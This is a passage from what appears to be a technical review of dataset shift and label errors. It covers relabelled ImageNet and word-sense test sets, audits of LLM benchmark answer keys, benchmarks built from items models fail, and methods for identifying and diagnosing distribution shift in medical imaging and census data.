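ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so models still learn from training labels made under the old rules. Relabelling the test set therefore seems to create an annotation shift, since the same photograph could get one label under the training rules and another under the test rules. No one has tested this inference directly on ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues mention such a shift as one possible reason why large models did badly on corrected labels, but they could not separate it from overfitting to errors in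 the training or validation labels with the data they had.

In the closest ImageNet experiment, Beyer and colleagues removed about 10% of the training images because a strong model disagreed with their labels. After long training, ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.5 points higher on the original test labels and 1.7 points higher on ReaL. If a mismatch between the old training labels and ReaL had been a large problem, one might expect the gain on ReaL to be clearly larger. But the researchers removed suspect labels without replacing them, and the model that identified them was itself trained on ImageNet's labels.

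Word-sense disambiguation provides a better test. In this task, a system chooses which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a test set of 4,917 such choices that other researchers had already corrected in 2022. They had eight versions of GPT-5.5 answer every item and selected the 363 on which at least six versions disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then judged these items independently, without knowing the existing labels. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label. This changed 211 labels, and the researchers removed 56 items on which the lexicographers could not agree or could not answer.

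They then scored the same predictions against all three sets of labels:

| System | Original | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems trained on older labelled text. SANDWiCH was the best of the four systems with the original labels, but it is ten points behind GPT-5.5 with the latest ones. The 2026 correction changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. For ConSeC, it changed 113 answers from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

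The researchers reviewed only labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, so corrections could more easily raise its score than lower it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been chosen, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 correction, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. The advantage isn't unique to GPT-5.5, then, though the language models may share some biases.

Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, the standard training text, to test whether the old labels were limiting the specialised systems' performance. The relabelling cost $866 and changed 21% of the labels. The team then retrained three systems, changing only the training labels. A version of ConSeC trained only on SemCor improved from 81.6% to 84.1% on the original test labels, from 82.3% to 87.6% on the 2022 labels and from 83.3% to 90.7% on the 2026 labels.

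Accuracy on the original test labels rose after GPT-5.5 relabelled the training data, so the relabelling probably removed real errors. If it had only replaced one convention with another, accuracy should have fallen. A mismatch between training and test labels may also have lowered the scores, which would explain the larger gains on corrected test labels. Philippov and colleagues attribute the larger gains to errors in the original test labels, which would hide part of any improvement. The gain on the 2026 labels is the least reliable, because GPT-5.5 both relabelled the training data and determined which test items the lexicographers saw.

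Someone who will use a model as it is and wants answers that follow the corrected labelling rules should trust the corrected score, even if the model's mistakes come from its training labels. But a researcher comparing network designs shouldn't conclude from the same score that one design is worse at recognising objects, because retraining on better labels might remove the difference.

### Errors in other language benchmarks

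Many benchmarks for language models reuse questions from older ones, including their mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Their method comes from educational testing. For each question, it fits a curve for the probability that a model's answer matches the key:

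P(match) = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, g is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, and u is the same probability for a very strong model. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with u fixed at 1 and once with u fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests the key is wrong. If a question is merely difficult, the few models that match the key are strong ones.

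GPT-5.4 classified the answer key as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. It did this by combining the responses of several strong models, so a mistake common to strong models could count as an error in the key. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand. They found that some errors came from automatic labelling rules, such as marking an answer correct because it had the required format. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer.

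They also found a model that may have learned a benchmark's errors. On preference benchmarks, where a model picks the best of several responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the incorrect answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its answers alone don't show which.

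Labels for computer code can also be wrong, even though a program either passes its tests or fails them. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study of how often language models reject correct programs. For one of its benchmarks, the published verification code defined the tests but never ran them. Farrag ran proper tests, and then found inputs that exposed defects in 79 more programs that had passed. When the models had to explain and fix each problem, the measured rate at which they rejected correct programs fell from 20.3% under the original scoring to 5.9% after the corrections. The 79 defects were real, but Farrag had looked for such inputs only among programs that the models rejected, so the search could only make the models look better.

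Land and Bikel cite a 2025 audit by Gema and colleagues, which found enough errors in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, to change the ranking of language models.

### Test items chosen because models fail them

When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This deliberate selection shift also raises the share of mislabelled items, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

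Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect with ReImageNet as the reference. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 66 supervised classifiers all got 1,892 wrong, or 3.8%. Among those images, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Guo expresses the relationship as

θ = πc/f

where π is the share of wrong labels before selection, f is the share of all images that survive it, c is the share of mislabelled images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Out of every 10,000 images, 1,110 are mislabelled and 380 survive. Since 61% of the survivors are mislabelled, about 232 of the 1,110 mislabelled images must have survived, so c is about 21%:

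θ = 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 0.61

Only 148 of the 8,890 correctly labelled images (1.7%) end up in the "hard" set, so a mislabelled image is about 12 times as likely to be there as a correctly labelled one.

A further 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several classes. Only 11% were what a benchmark maker wants, correctly labelled images of a single class that every model misclassified. The effect was weaker when selection required only that one ResNet-50 misclassify the image. A quarter of the images then survived, and 28% of those were mislabelled.

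On ImageNet, the share of wrong labels rose fairly predictably as selection rules kept fewer images, but ImageNet-A's rule was an exception. ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and contains images that a model misclassified when choosing only among those 200. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's validation images, 2.3% of them were kept. Based on the usual pattern, 60% of these would be mislabelled, but only 24% were.

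The formula helps explain this. When Guo let the model choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of them were mislabelled. Restricting the choice to 200 classes therefore cut f to a third. But c also fell, from about 30% to about 9%, so θ hardly changed and the rule became stricter without getting better at picking out mislabelled images.

The published ImageNet-A may have no more errors than ImageNet itself, since its makers also selected clear images by hand. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked a sample of 200 images and could not decide on 60. Of the other 140, the annotator found 10% mislabelled. This is weak evidence, because the share for the whole sample lies anywhere between 7% and 37%, depending on how one counts the undecided images.

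ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of failures, had worse labels. About 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of 103 models very little. Guo found a Kendall's τ of 0.93 between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, so only about 3.5% of pairs of models swapped places. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The ranking was probably stable because the models differed so much in strength, whereas the changes on ReImageNet were among models within about two points of each other.

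The effect on accuracy depended on the scoring. When Guo accepted either the old label or the corrected classes, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only the corrected classes counted, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contained a class. The first method exaggerates the improvement because it still gives credit for wrong labels.

Benchmark makers can still select images that classifiers get wrong if they then check the labels. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 for which both ReaL and ReImageNet give the original label and no other. Models not used in the selection got 44% of these right, compared with 22% of the full 5,735, so the remaining images were still difficult.

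### How far to trust the new labels

ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but they would agree on 77% by chance because most labels are right. The original label is wrong according to at least one of them for 9,858 images, and according to both for only 3,008 of these. Guo's main result holds with either reference, but neither is conclusive about a single image.

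Models may also influence the new labels. ReaL's raters could accept only the original label or classes that a model had proposed. Guo found this to be the main reason more of the original labels count as wrong under ReaL than under ReImageNet, since ReaL's raters accepted none of these classes for 6% of images. Volkov and colleagues hid which model had made each suggestion but acknowledge that the suggestions may still have influenced their annotators. The lexicographers in the word-sense study saw certain senses highlighted, though they were told not to treat these as hints.

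Annotators who work without model suggestions, however, may miss labels they would have accepted. In an earlier study by the Prague group, annotators reviewed difficult images for which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half the cases they accepted its answer or added it to their own. A reasonable compromise is to hide the suggestions for a random part of the test set and compare the results. Annotators should also check a random sample of the labels that match every model's prediction, or they will miss errors that the models share with the old labels.

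Relabelling also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones if it lets a model match any of several labels, because most papers since 2012 report accuracy with one label per image. Volkov and colleagues therefore also offer 38,628 crops that each contain a single labelled object and can be scored the old way. However, the crops are a different and harder test, on which EVA-02's accuracy falls from 91% to 78%. A simpler option is to report scores on both the original and the corrected labels, as Guo advises. Developers can do this without running a model again if they have kept its predictions, as Philippov and colleagues did.

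Some items have no single right answer, however carefully they are checked. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 disputed word-sense items. Removing such items makes a test cleaner but easier, as in the imaginary benchmark whose makers dropped disputed scans. Accepting several answers keeps the items but makes a guess more likely to be right.

Another option is to merge classes that experts cannot reliably tell apart. When Philippov and colleagues grouped similar dictionary senses, full agreement among the lexicographers rose to 63.1%, partly because fewer options make chance agreement more likely. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the whole test rose from 95.6% to 98.7%. Merging suits a user who needs only the broad meaning of a word, but it would hide mistakes from a dictionary maker who needs the finer distinctions. Philippov and colleagues published each lexicographer's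 choices, so researchers can score models against the range of expert answers instead of a single label.

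## Identifying which shift has occurred, from 2020

Reweighting, harmonisation and relabelling correct different shifts, so developers need to know which shift has occurred. Often they know only that a model does worse at a new hospital or that its outputs have changed. In 2020, Castro and colleagues, who separated the underlying case from its record and its label, recommended that developers first work out how the data arose, especially whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image.

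### Does the image cause the label?

Their test is to imagine editing the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label.

To plan radiotherapy, doctors outline a prostate tumour on an MRI scan. Changing the scan's pixels could change the outline, but not the reverse. A model that learns to draw such outlines therefore predicts an effect (the outline) from its cause (the scan), which Castro and colleagues call a causal task.

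By contrast, predicting a biopsy result from a photograph of a skin lesion is an anticausal task, meaning that the model infers a cause from its effect. The cancer affects how the lesion looks, but editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result, because a laboratory determines whether the lesion is melanoma by examining tissue.

The same photographs can be used for both kinds of task. Doctors often examine a lesion by eye and record it as benign, suspicious or malignant, and predicting those labels is a causal task. Other cases are less clear. A label taken from a radiologist's report may depend on blood tests as well as the image, and an experienced doctor's visual labels may agree with the biopsy so often that they could be treated as the true diagnosis. Castro and colleagues give no rule for such cases and advise researchers to state their assumption so that others can dispute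 it.

The causal direction matters because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effect. An older patient population may change the mix of prostate scans, P(X), while doctors still outline any given scan in the same way, so P(Y∣X) stays the same. Melanoma may become more common, which changes P(Y), while its appearance, P(X∣Y), stays the same. Importance weighting by q(x)/p(x) relies on P(Y∣X) staying the same, and weighting by q(y)/p(y) relies on P(X∣Y) staying the same.

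The causal direction between image and label also affects what a model can learn from unlabelled images. Unlabelled prostate scans contain no information about how doctors draw outlines, so in theory semi-supervised learning cannot fundamentally help with that task. It is more likely to help with biopsy labels, because photographs of cancers and harmless moles may form separate clusters. Castro and colleagues knew of no systematic test of this prediction in medical imaging, and they note that unlabelled data can still make an imperfect model less variable.

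### Five shifts and what can correct them

Castro and colleagues divide dataset shift into five types, using Z for the patient's actual anatomy.

| Shift | Task | What changes | Correctable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z) | Yes, if the training data cover the new cases |
| Annotation | Causal | P(Y∣X) | Only if developers know how the labelling changed |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y) | Yes, if P(X∣Y) is stable |
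| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(Z∣Y) | Only with strong assumptions about the change |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X∣Z) | Often, if the correction leaves signs of disease intact |

Under population shift, a model that has learned P(Y∣X) correctly needs no correction, although its average accuracy may change if the new cases are harder. A model too simple to learn P(Y∣X) may need reweighting. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which harmless signs of age changed the chance of disease for a given scan. That task was anticausal because the label was the patient's true condition.

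For prevalence shift, developers can take the new class frequencies from an epidemiological study or estimate them from the model's outputs.

Annotation shift usually requires people to look at some of the images again, unless the hospitals kept enough detail to convert one labelling rule into the other. For example, if both stored severity grades from 0 to 4, but one counts disease from grade 1 and the other from grade 2, a few lines of code can make the labels match. This doesn't work if they stored only "positive" and "negative", because the grade 1 cases can't be told apart from the others.

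Manifestation shift means that the same disease affects the body differently. An example is the hypothetical disease that became milder, so that the classifier detected 60% of cases instead of 90%. Developers can't tell from unlabelled scans of the new patients which faint marks are disease. If they knew that every tumour was now 30% smaller, they could shrink the tumours in the training images, but they seldom know the change that exactly. In practice they need labelled examples from the new patients.

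The usual remedies for acquisition shift are harmonisation and domain adaptation, though domain adaptation can do harm if prevalence has changed too.

Selection can resemble several of these types of shift. Discarding blurred scans has an effect similar to acquisition shift, and choosing patients by anatomy has an effect similar to population shift. Developers can also cause prevalence shift, for example by training a tumour-outlining model only on patches that contain tumour.

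### A procedure that starts from the records

Castro and colleagues turn the classification into six steps:

1. Gather information about how people collected and labelled the data. This includes who took part, which devices and protocols the sites used, how annotators worked, and which cases failed quality control.
2. Decide whether the image causes the label or the reverse.
3. Look for differences between the datasets. In a causal task, check for population and annotation shift. In an anticausal task, check for prevalence and manifestation shift.
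4. Check for differences in how the sites acquired the images, and consider harmonisation or domain adaptation.
5. Determine whether selection depended on the images, the labels or both.
6. Draw a diagram of all the assumed causes, shifts and selections.

A team can do much of this before it has any images from the new hospital, and someone who works there can point out errors in the diagram. But the procedure depends on records, and ImageNet's makers never published their agreement thresholds, so no one could complete the first step for that dataset.

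### When images and labels cannot settle the question

Without records, developers might hope to identify the shift from the data. But two different histories can produce exactly the same data.

Suppose hospital A's scanner shows the severity of a disease as a brightness reading, and its doctors diagnose the disease from severity 5 upwards. At hospital B, the readings have the same distribution, but doctors diagnose the disease from a reading of 4, so P(Y∣X) has changed. B may have the same kind of patients and scanner as A but a laxer rule. Alternatively, B may use A's rule, but its patients are all one point sicker and its scanner reads one point low. In that case, B's doctors allow for the scanner's error and treat a reading of 4 as severity 5.

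Both histories give the same readings and labels, so no statistical test on these data could tell them apart, however many patients B had. In either case, adding one point to B's readings would make a model from A agree with B's labels. If B's scanner reads low, this would find patients the model had missed, but if B's rule is laxer, it would make the model diagnose people with severity 4, whom A's doctors consider healthy. Someone could find out which history is true by scanning the same patients on both machines or reading the two hospitals' grading rules.

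In a Delft master's thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) makes this distinction by defining annotation shift as a change in P(assigned label∣true state), whereas Castro and colleagues express it as a change in P(Y∣X). Under her definition, only the laxer rule is an annotation shift. Her definition also covers anticausal tasks, such as when two laboratories use different cut-offs to call the same tissue cancerous. However, the true state is usually unknown, so researchers can't measure the shift directly.

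### Looking at the direction of errors

Ianatchkova instead combines three indirect checks on two labelled datasets, A and B:

- Train a classifier to tell A's inputs from B's.
- Compare how often each label occurs.
- Train one model on A and another on B, test both on both datasets, and record whether their labels are too high or too low.

For the last check she uses the "net direction", the share of predictions above the assigned label minus the share below it. With two classes, this equals the share of cases the model calls positive minus the share labelled positive. If B has a laxer rule, A's model should call too few cases positive at B, and B's model should call too many positive at A.

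She tested the checks on simulated patients, with 5,000 in each dataset. Severity in A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's input is severity plus some random error, and the label is positive when severity is 0 or higher. Each simulation changes something in B. The next table gives approximate results calculated from three of her settings, assuming well-fitted models.

| Change in B | Net direction, A's model on B | Net direction, B's model on A | Accuracy in telling A from B |
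|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive from −0.7 | −26 points | +28 points | 50% |
| Mean severity 0.7 higher | −2 points | +6 points | 62% |
| Scanner reads 1 lower | −31 points | +31 points | 67% |

These values fit the patterns Ianatchkova reports, except that her text swaps the two directions for the changed labelling rule. The directions shown here follow from her own thresholds.

The change in prevalence hardly affects the direction of errors, but the changes in labelling and scanner both reverse it. Only the input check can distinguish the labelling change from the scanner change, because a new labelling rule doesn't change the inputs. But the check can miss a scanner change. In the two-hospital example, sicker patients hid the scanner's effect on the readings, so a classifier could not have distinguished the hospitals, and the result would have looked like an annotation shift.

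A detectable difference in the inputs may also be harmless. When Ianatchkova changed only a feature unrelated to the disease, the datasets became easy to tell apart, but the models' errors barely changed. When that feature also contained information about the label, the models relied on it and did much worse on the other dataset. Removing the feature returned the results to near normal.

The next experiment used 6,724 hip X-rays with osteoarthritis grades. Dataset A counted a hip as positive from grade 2, and dataset B contained the same images with one deliberate change. A's model already classified too many hips as positive on dataset A, with a net direction of +12 points, so the other figures should be compared with +12 rather than with zero.

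| Change in B | A's model on B | B's model on A | Accuracy in telling A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from grade 1 | −2 points | +18 points | 51% |
| Positive from grade 1, and 80% of grade 0 hips removed | −24 points | +9 points | not given in her text |

When she removed the grade 0 hips without changing the rule, the net directions were small and similar to each other. When she blurred B's images and reduced their contrast, a classifier distinguished the datasets perfectly, and both net directions stayed positive.

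The hip results are weaker support than they seem. When only the grading rule changed, A's model saw the same images in both datasets and so made the same predictions. Its fall from +12 to −2 reflects only the extra positive labels in B. The +18 for B's model is more informative, but it is only 6 points above the +12, and some of that gap could be chance variation between training runs. The input check also did poorly when most of the healthiest hips were missing, telling the datasets apart only 53% of the time.

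Ianatchkova presents the checks as a way to compare explanations, not as proof. They suit cases where an annotation rule has become stricter or laxer, but if annotators at one hospital are more careless, their errors may go in both directions and leave no pattern. She has not yet tried the checks on hospitals that differ in several ways at once. She says stronger evidence would need something closer to the patients' true condition, such as expert consensus or later outcomes.

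### Detecting a shift without labels

A hospital using a model may wait weeks for biopsy results, so researchers have also looked for ways to detect shifts from unlabelled images. One approach checks each image separately and flags those unlike the training data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) showed that this approach can miss a large change in the mix of cases. The paper tested a method that flags images on which a classifier has low confidence, set to raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar images. The method flagged 80% of handwritten 5s when the classifier had learned every digit except 5, but 4% when the classifier had learned all ten digits and the new data consisted entirely of 5s.

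A dataset can shift even when every example in it looks normal. A clinic could start treating only patients over 60 without any one patient looking out of place, and no single image of the digit 5 is unusual if the training data contained many of them. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole samples rather than checking examples one at a time.

Such a comparison can show that something has changed without showing what. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method intended to identify the type of shift as well. It uses two tests to compare new, unlabelled images with a labelled reference set representing the data on which developers validated the model.

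The output test compares the probabilities that the model gives to each class. For each class, it calculates the share of images in each set at or below every probability, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. The feature test uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of features, then measures how far apart the two sets are with the same kind of distance that kernel mean matching minimises. The software repeatedly shuffles the images between the sets and remeasures this distance to judge whether the original is larger than chance would produce.

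The full procedure is as follows:

1. Run both tests, with a stricter significance level to allow for running several at once. If neither finds a difference, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the prevalence in the new images from the model's outputs.
3. Drop cases from the reference set until it has the same prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
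5. If the difference remains, report a covariate shift and repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before step 3 but no longer do, report a prevalence shift as well.

Roschewitz and colleagues use "covariate shift" for changes in both scanners and patients, and acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. Their definition requires P(Y∣X) to stay the same, which may not be true when the scanner changes. It is safer to read a finding of covariate shift as a difference between the images that the estimated prevalence does not explain.

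### The assumption and the weights

Step 2 uses the usual definition of prevalence shift, which assumes that P(X∣Y) is stable. An earlier version of the paper, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (2024), adds that P(X) stays the same. That is generally false, because a hospital with more sick patients has more images that show disease. A reviewer noticed the mistake, and the published paper corrects it.

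Both versions also invert the ratio to estimate, giving it as P_ref(Y)/P_test(Y). The estimator comes from *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2024), which defines the weight as the target frequency divided by the source frequency. If 4% of reference patients and 20% of new patients have pneumonia, the weight for pneumonia is 0.20/0.04 = 5. Multiplying the reference prevalence by this weight gives the correct 20%, whereas the inverted ratio would give 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%. The formulas in the 2024 version use the correct ratio, so the error seems to be in the wording and may not have affected the experiments.

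### How often the method is right

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and photographs of retinas from three countries. They created shifts by resampling, for example by drawing more images from one scanner, and repeated each test on 200 samples.

The next table shows how often each test detected a change with 1,000 chest X-rays.

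| Change | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women, from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Scans from one of two scanners, from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

The output test detected the change in the share of women no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. Using both tests together raised the average detection rate to nearly 100%. Features from networks trained without labels detected subtle changes better than features from the diagnostic model, whose training had tuned it to signs of disease. A network trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet sometimes outperformed one trained on medical images.

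With 500 new images, or 250 mammography exams, the full procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time on average and covariate shifts 87%. When both the share of women and the prevalence had changed, it was right 75% of the time. In the 2024 version, which used a slightly different collection of datasets, accuracy for mixed shifts averaged 85% with 1,000 images. It was 100% for the retinal photographs and 75% to 79% for the Spanish X-rays and the mammograms.

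These rates may be too optimistic for a hospital that buys a new scanner. Most of the simulated shifts changed the proportions of scanners or sites already in the data, so the diagnostic model had probably trained on images from them. An unfamiliar scanner could disturb the model's outputs much more, and the prevalence estimate depends on those outputs.

### What the wrong remedy does

Suppose the imaginary classifier detects 90% of the sick and wrongly reports disease in 20% of the healthy, at a hospital where 5% of patients are sick. A new scanner raises the false-positive rate to 30%, while prevalence and sensitivity stay the same. The classifier now reports disease in

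0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 33%

of patients. A prevalence estimator that assumes the old error rates would calculate (0.33 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 19%. Correcting the outputs for this imaginary rise in disease would turn a 30% chance of disease into 65%. The scanner has already made healthy patients look sick, and the correction makes the false alarms worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues found the same problem on real X-rays. In their 2024 version, they corrected a pneumonia model with Wen and colleagues' method. When prevalence rose from 3% to 20%, the correction restored the model's calibration. When the share of scans from one scanner rose from 40% to 90% instead, the correction made calibration much worse. When both changed, the correction did not restore calibration.

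The opposite mistake is to match the scores to the reference data when disease has become more common, which hides the additional cases.

The example also shows that the identification method can mistake a scanner change for a prevalence shift. At step 3, the software would resample the reference set to a prevalence of 19%. The old classifier would label 33% of those patients as diseased, the same share as on the new scanner. The output test compares whole distributions, so it might still detect a difference. If it didn't, step 5 would wrongly identify a prevalence shift. This error is most likely when the new scanner changes the scores in much the same way as extra disease would.

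One of the paper's reviewers also objected that changes in the model's outputs may reflect poor generalisation rather than a real change in prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they also use image features. These features help to show that a scanner has changed, but they don't make the prevalence estimate more reliable once it has. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper never tests whether using the method to choose a remedy improves the model's performance. The published version still lacks this test, although the X-ray example shows the harm a wrong choice can do.

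### Sample size and shifts that go unnoticed

A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day needs 10 days to collect 500 and 20 days to collect 1,000. If it always tests the latest 500, half of them will still come from the old scanner five days after it is replaced. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. The false-alarm rate was around 5% on most of the datasets, so a hospital that tested a fresh sample every week would get two or three a year.

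Resampling also shrinks the reference set. If 4% of 2,000 reference X-rays show pneumonia, there are 80 cases. To raise the prevalence to 20%, the software must keep those 80 and only 320 of the others, which leaves 400 reference images for the second feature test. A real difference between scanners could then stop being significant because the test is weaker, and the method would report only a prevalence shift. Repeating the test with 400 reference images drawn at random would show how much of the change comes from the smaller sample.

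Very large samples cause the reverse problem. Prevalence estimates are never exact, so with enough images the test will detect the small mismatch that remains after resampling and indicate a covariate shift even if only the prevalence has changed. Neither test measures accuracy, so a significant result also does not show whether the shift is harmful.

Some shifts cannot be detected without new labels, however large the sample. If doctors adopt a new grading rule, the images and the model's outputs stay the same, so a method that uses no new labels will detect no shift. A manifestation shift may look like a covariate shift, so a hospital might try harmonisation when it actually needs new labelled cases.

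Routine records of scanners, software versions and patients' ages can distinguish a new machine from a new population, which the two tests cannot. But they miss changes in anything the hospital doesn't record, and they don't reveal prevalence. If several explanations remain, the hospital can have experts label a random sample of new cases, using the original rule and, where possible, evidence other than the image. A small sample may not be enough to check the model's errors, though. If 5% of patients are sick, 200 random cases will include only about 10 sick ones, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on 10 patients has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points.

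## Population shift and changed relations between inputs and labels, from 2021

Once developers have labels from a new population, they can estimate how much of the loss of accuracy comes from a different mix of cases and how much from a change in what an input implies about the label, P(Y∣X). Reweighting the old cases can correct the mix but can't supply a relation between inputs and labels that those cases don't contain.

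Researchers have studied this question mostly with tabular data about people. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to label it, whereas a row of census data omits much of what determines a person's income.

### Income in different states

For years, researchers usually tested algorithmic fairness methods on the Adult dataset, in which a model predicts whether a person in a 1994 US survey earned more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 papers that used it in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They also found that the $50,000 threshold distorted the results. Only about 11% of women earned more than that, so a model could be right about 89% of them by always predicting the lower income. A simple model was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% overall.

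Their replacement, Folktables, is a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. It has five tasks, each with separate data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task covers 1.66 million people in 2018. Researchers still use Folktables; for example, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) draws its training and target data from chosen states and years.

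The questionnaire and the $50,000 threshold are the same everywhere, so differences between states are not annotation shift. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the others, its accuracy could rise or fall unpredictably. A national model trained on 2014 data was also slightly less accurate on data from later years, possibly because wages rose while the threshold stayed at $50,000.

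Separate models for each state were 82.8% accurate on average, compared with 81.7% for one national model. This suggests that people with the same age, job and education tend to have different incomes in different states, but the gap could also arise because 50 models together can fit more complicated patterns than one.

### Unrecorded local factors

P(Y∣X) can change between states even if nothing changes in how each person's circumstances determine their income. If u is a factor missing from the data, then

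P(Y∣X) = Σ P(Y∣X, u) P(u∣X)

where the sum runs over the values of u. A change in how common each value is among otherwise similar people therefore changes P(Y∣X).

Suppose that in each of two states, A and B, 70% of graduates who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, as do 30% of other graduates. In state A, 90% of graduates are fluent, so 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66% of all graduates earn more than $50,000. In state B, only 20% are fluent, so the figure is 38%. A model trained in A without data on fluency predicts that every graduate earns more than $50,000, which is correct for 66% of graduates in A and 38% in B.

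If fluency were an input, the model would predict a high income only for fluent graduates and be right 70% of the time in both states. The shift would then change only the mix of inputs, which the model could handle. So whether a new population changes P(Y∣X) depends partly on which attributes the data include for each person.

A new feature helps only if it varies within the training data. If employers in state B pay everyone less for the same work, recording each person's state won't help a model trained only on data from state A, because everyone in that data is from A. Developers then need labelled cases from B.

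### Splitting the loss into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to measure these effects. Let p and q be the distributions of inputs in the training and target data, and let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the model's error rates for input x in each. Comparing R_p(x) with R_q(x) makes sense only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so they define a shared distribution, s, which is high only where both p and q are high:

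s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in error is then

E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + (E_s[R_q] − E_s[R_p]) + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

where E_s, for example, means an average over the shared distribution. The three brackets, in order, measure:

- **familiar hard cases**, which the training data cover but the model often gets wrong, and which are more common in the target data;
- **a changed relation**, meaning different error rates for the same inputs;
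- **unfamiliar cases**, which are common in the target data but rare or absent in training.

Suppose that 20% of people in state A and 80% in state B have degrees. The model's error rate for people without degrees is 10% in both states, but its error rate for graduates is 30% in A and 40% in B. Its overall error is then 14% in A and 34% in B. The shared distribution gives each group the same weight, 0.8 × 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16 before scaling, so graduates make up half of it. Over that mix, the error is 20% with A's error rates and 25% with B's. Of the 20-point rise from A to B, familiar hard cases account for 20 − 14 = 6 points, the changed relation between inputs and labels for 25 − 20 = 5, and unfamiliar cases for 34 − 25 = 9.

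These shares depend on the choice of the shared distribution, s. The 10-point rise in the error rate for graduates would contribute 8 points if weighted by B's mix but only 2 if weighted by A's. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little under other definitions of s, but a statement that the changed relation caused "25% of the loss" is less exact than it sounds.

With real data, they train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, its estimated probability that a case comes from the target data is q/(p + q). They weight each training case by this probability and each target case by one minus this probability. No weight can exceed 1 before scaling, which avoids the very large weights that q/p can produce.

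The experiments tested the method on predicting whether people have jobs, using 2018 Folktables data. Two deliberately skewed the ages in the training sample. Another trained a model on West Virginia data without education and used it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The table gives each part's contribution to the rise in error, in percentage points.

| Training data | Familiar hard cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
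|---|---|---|---|
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

A different remedy helped in each case. When the training data contained nobody over 25, retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but too rare, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%. The two retrained models probably had different training data, so these figures don't show that reweighting is better than collecting data. In the West Virginia experiment, adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

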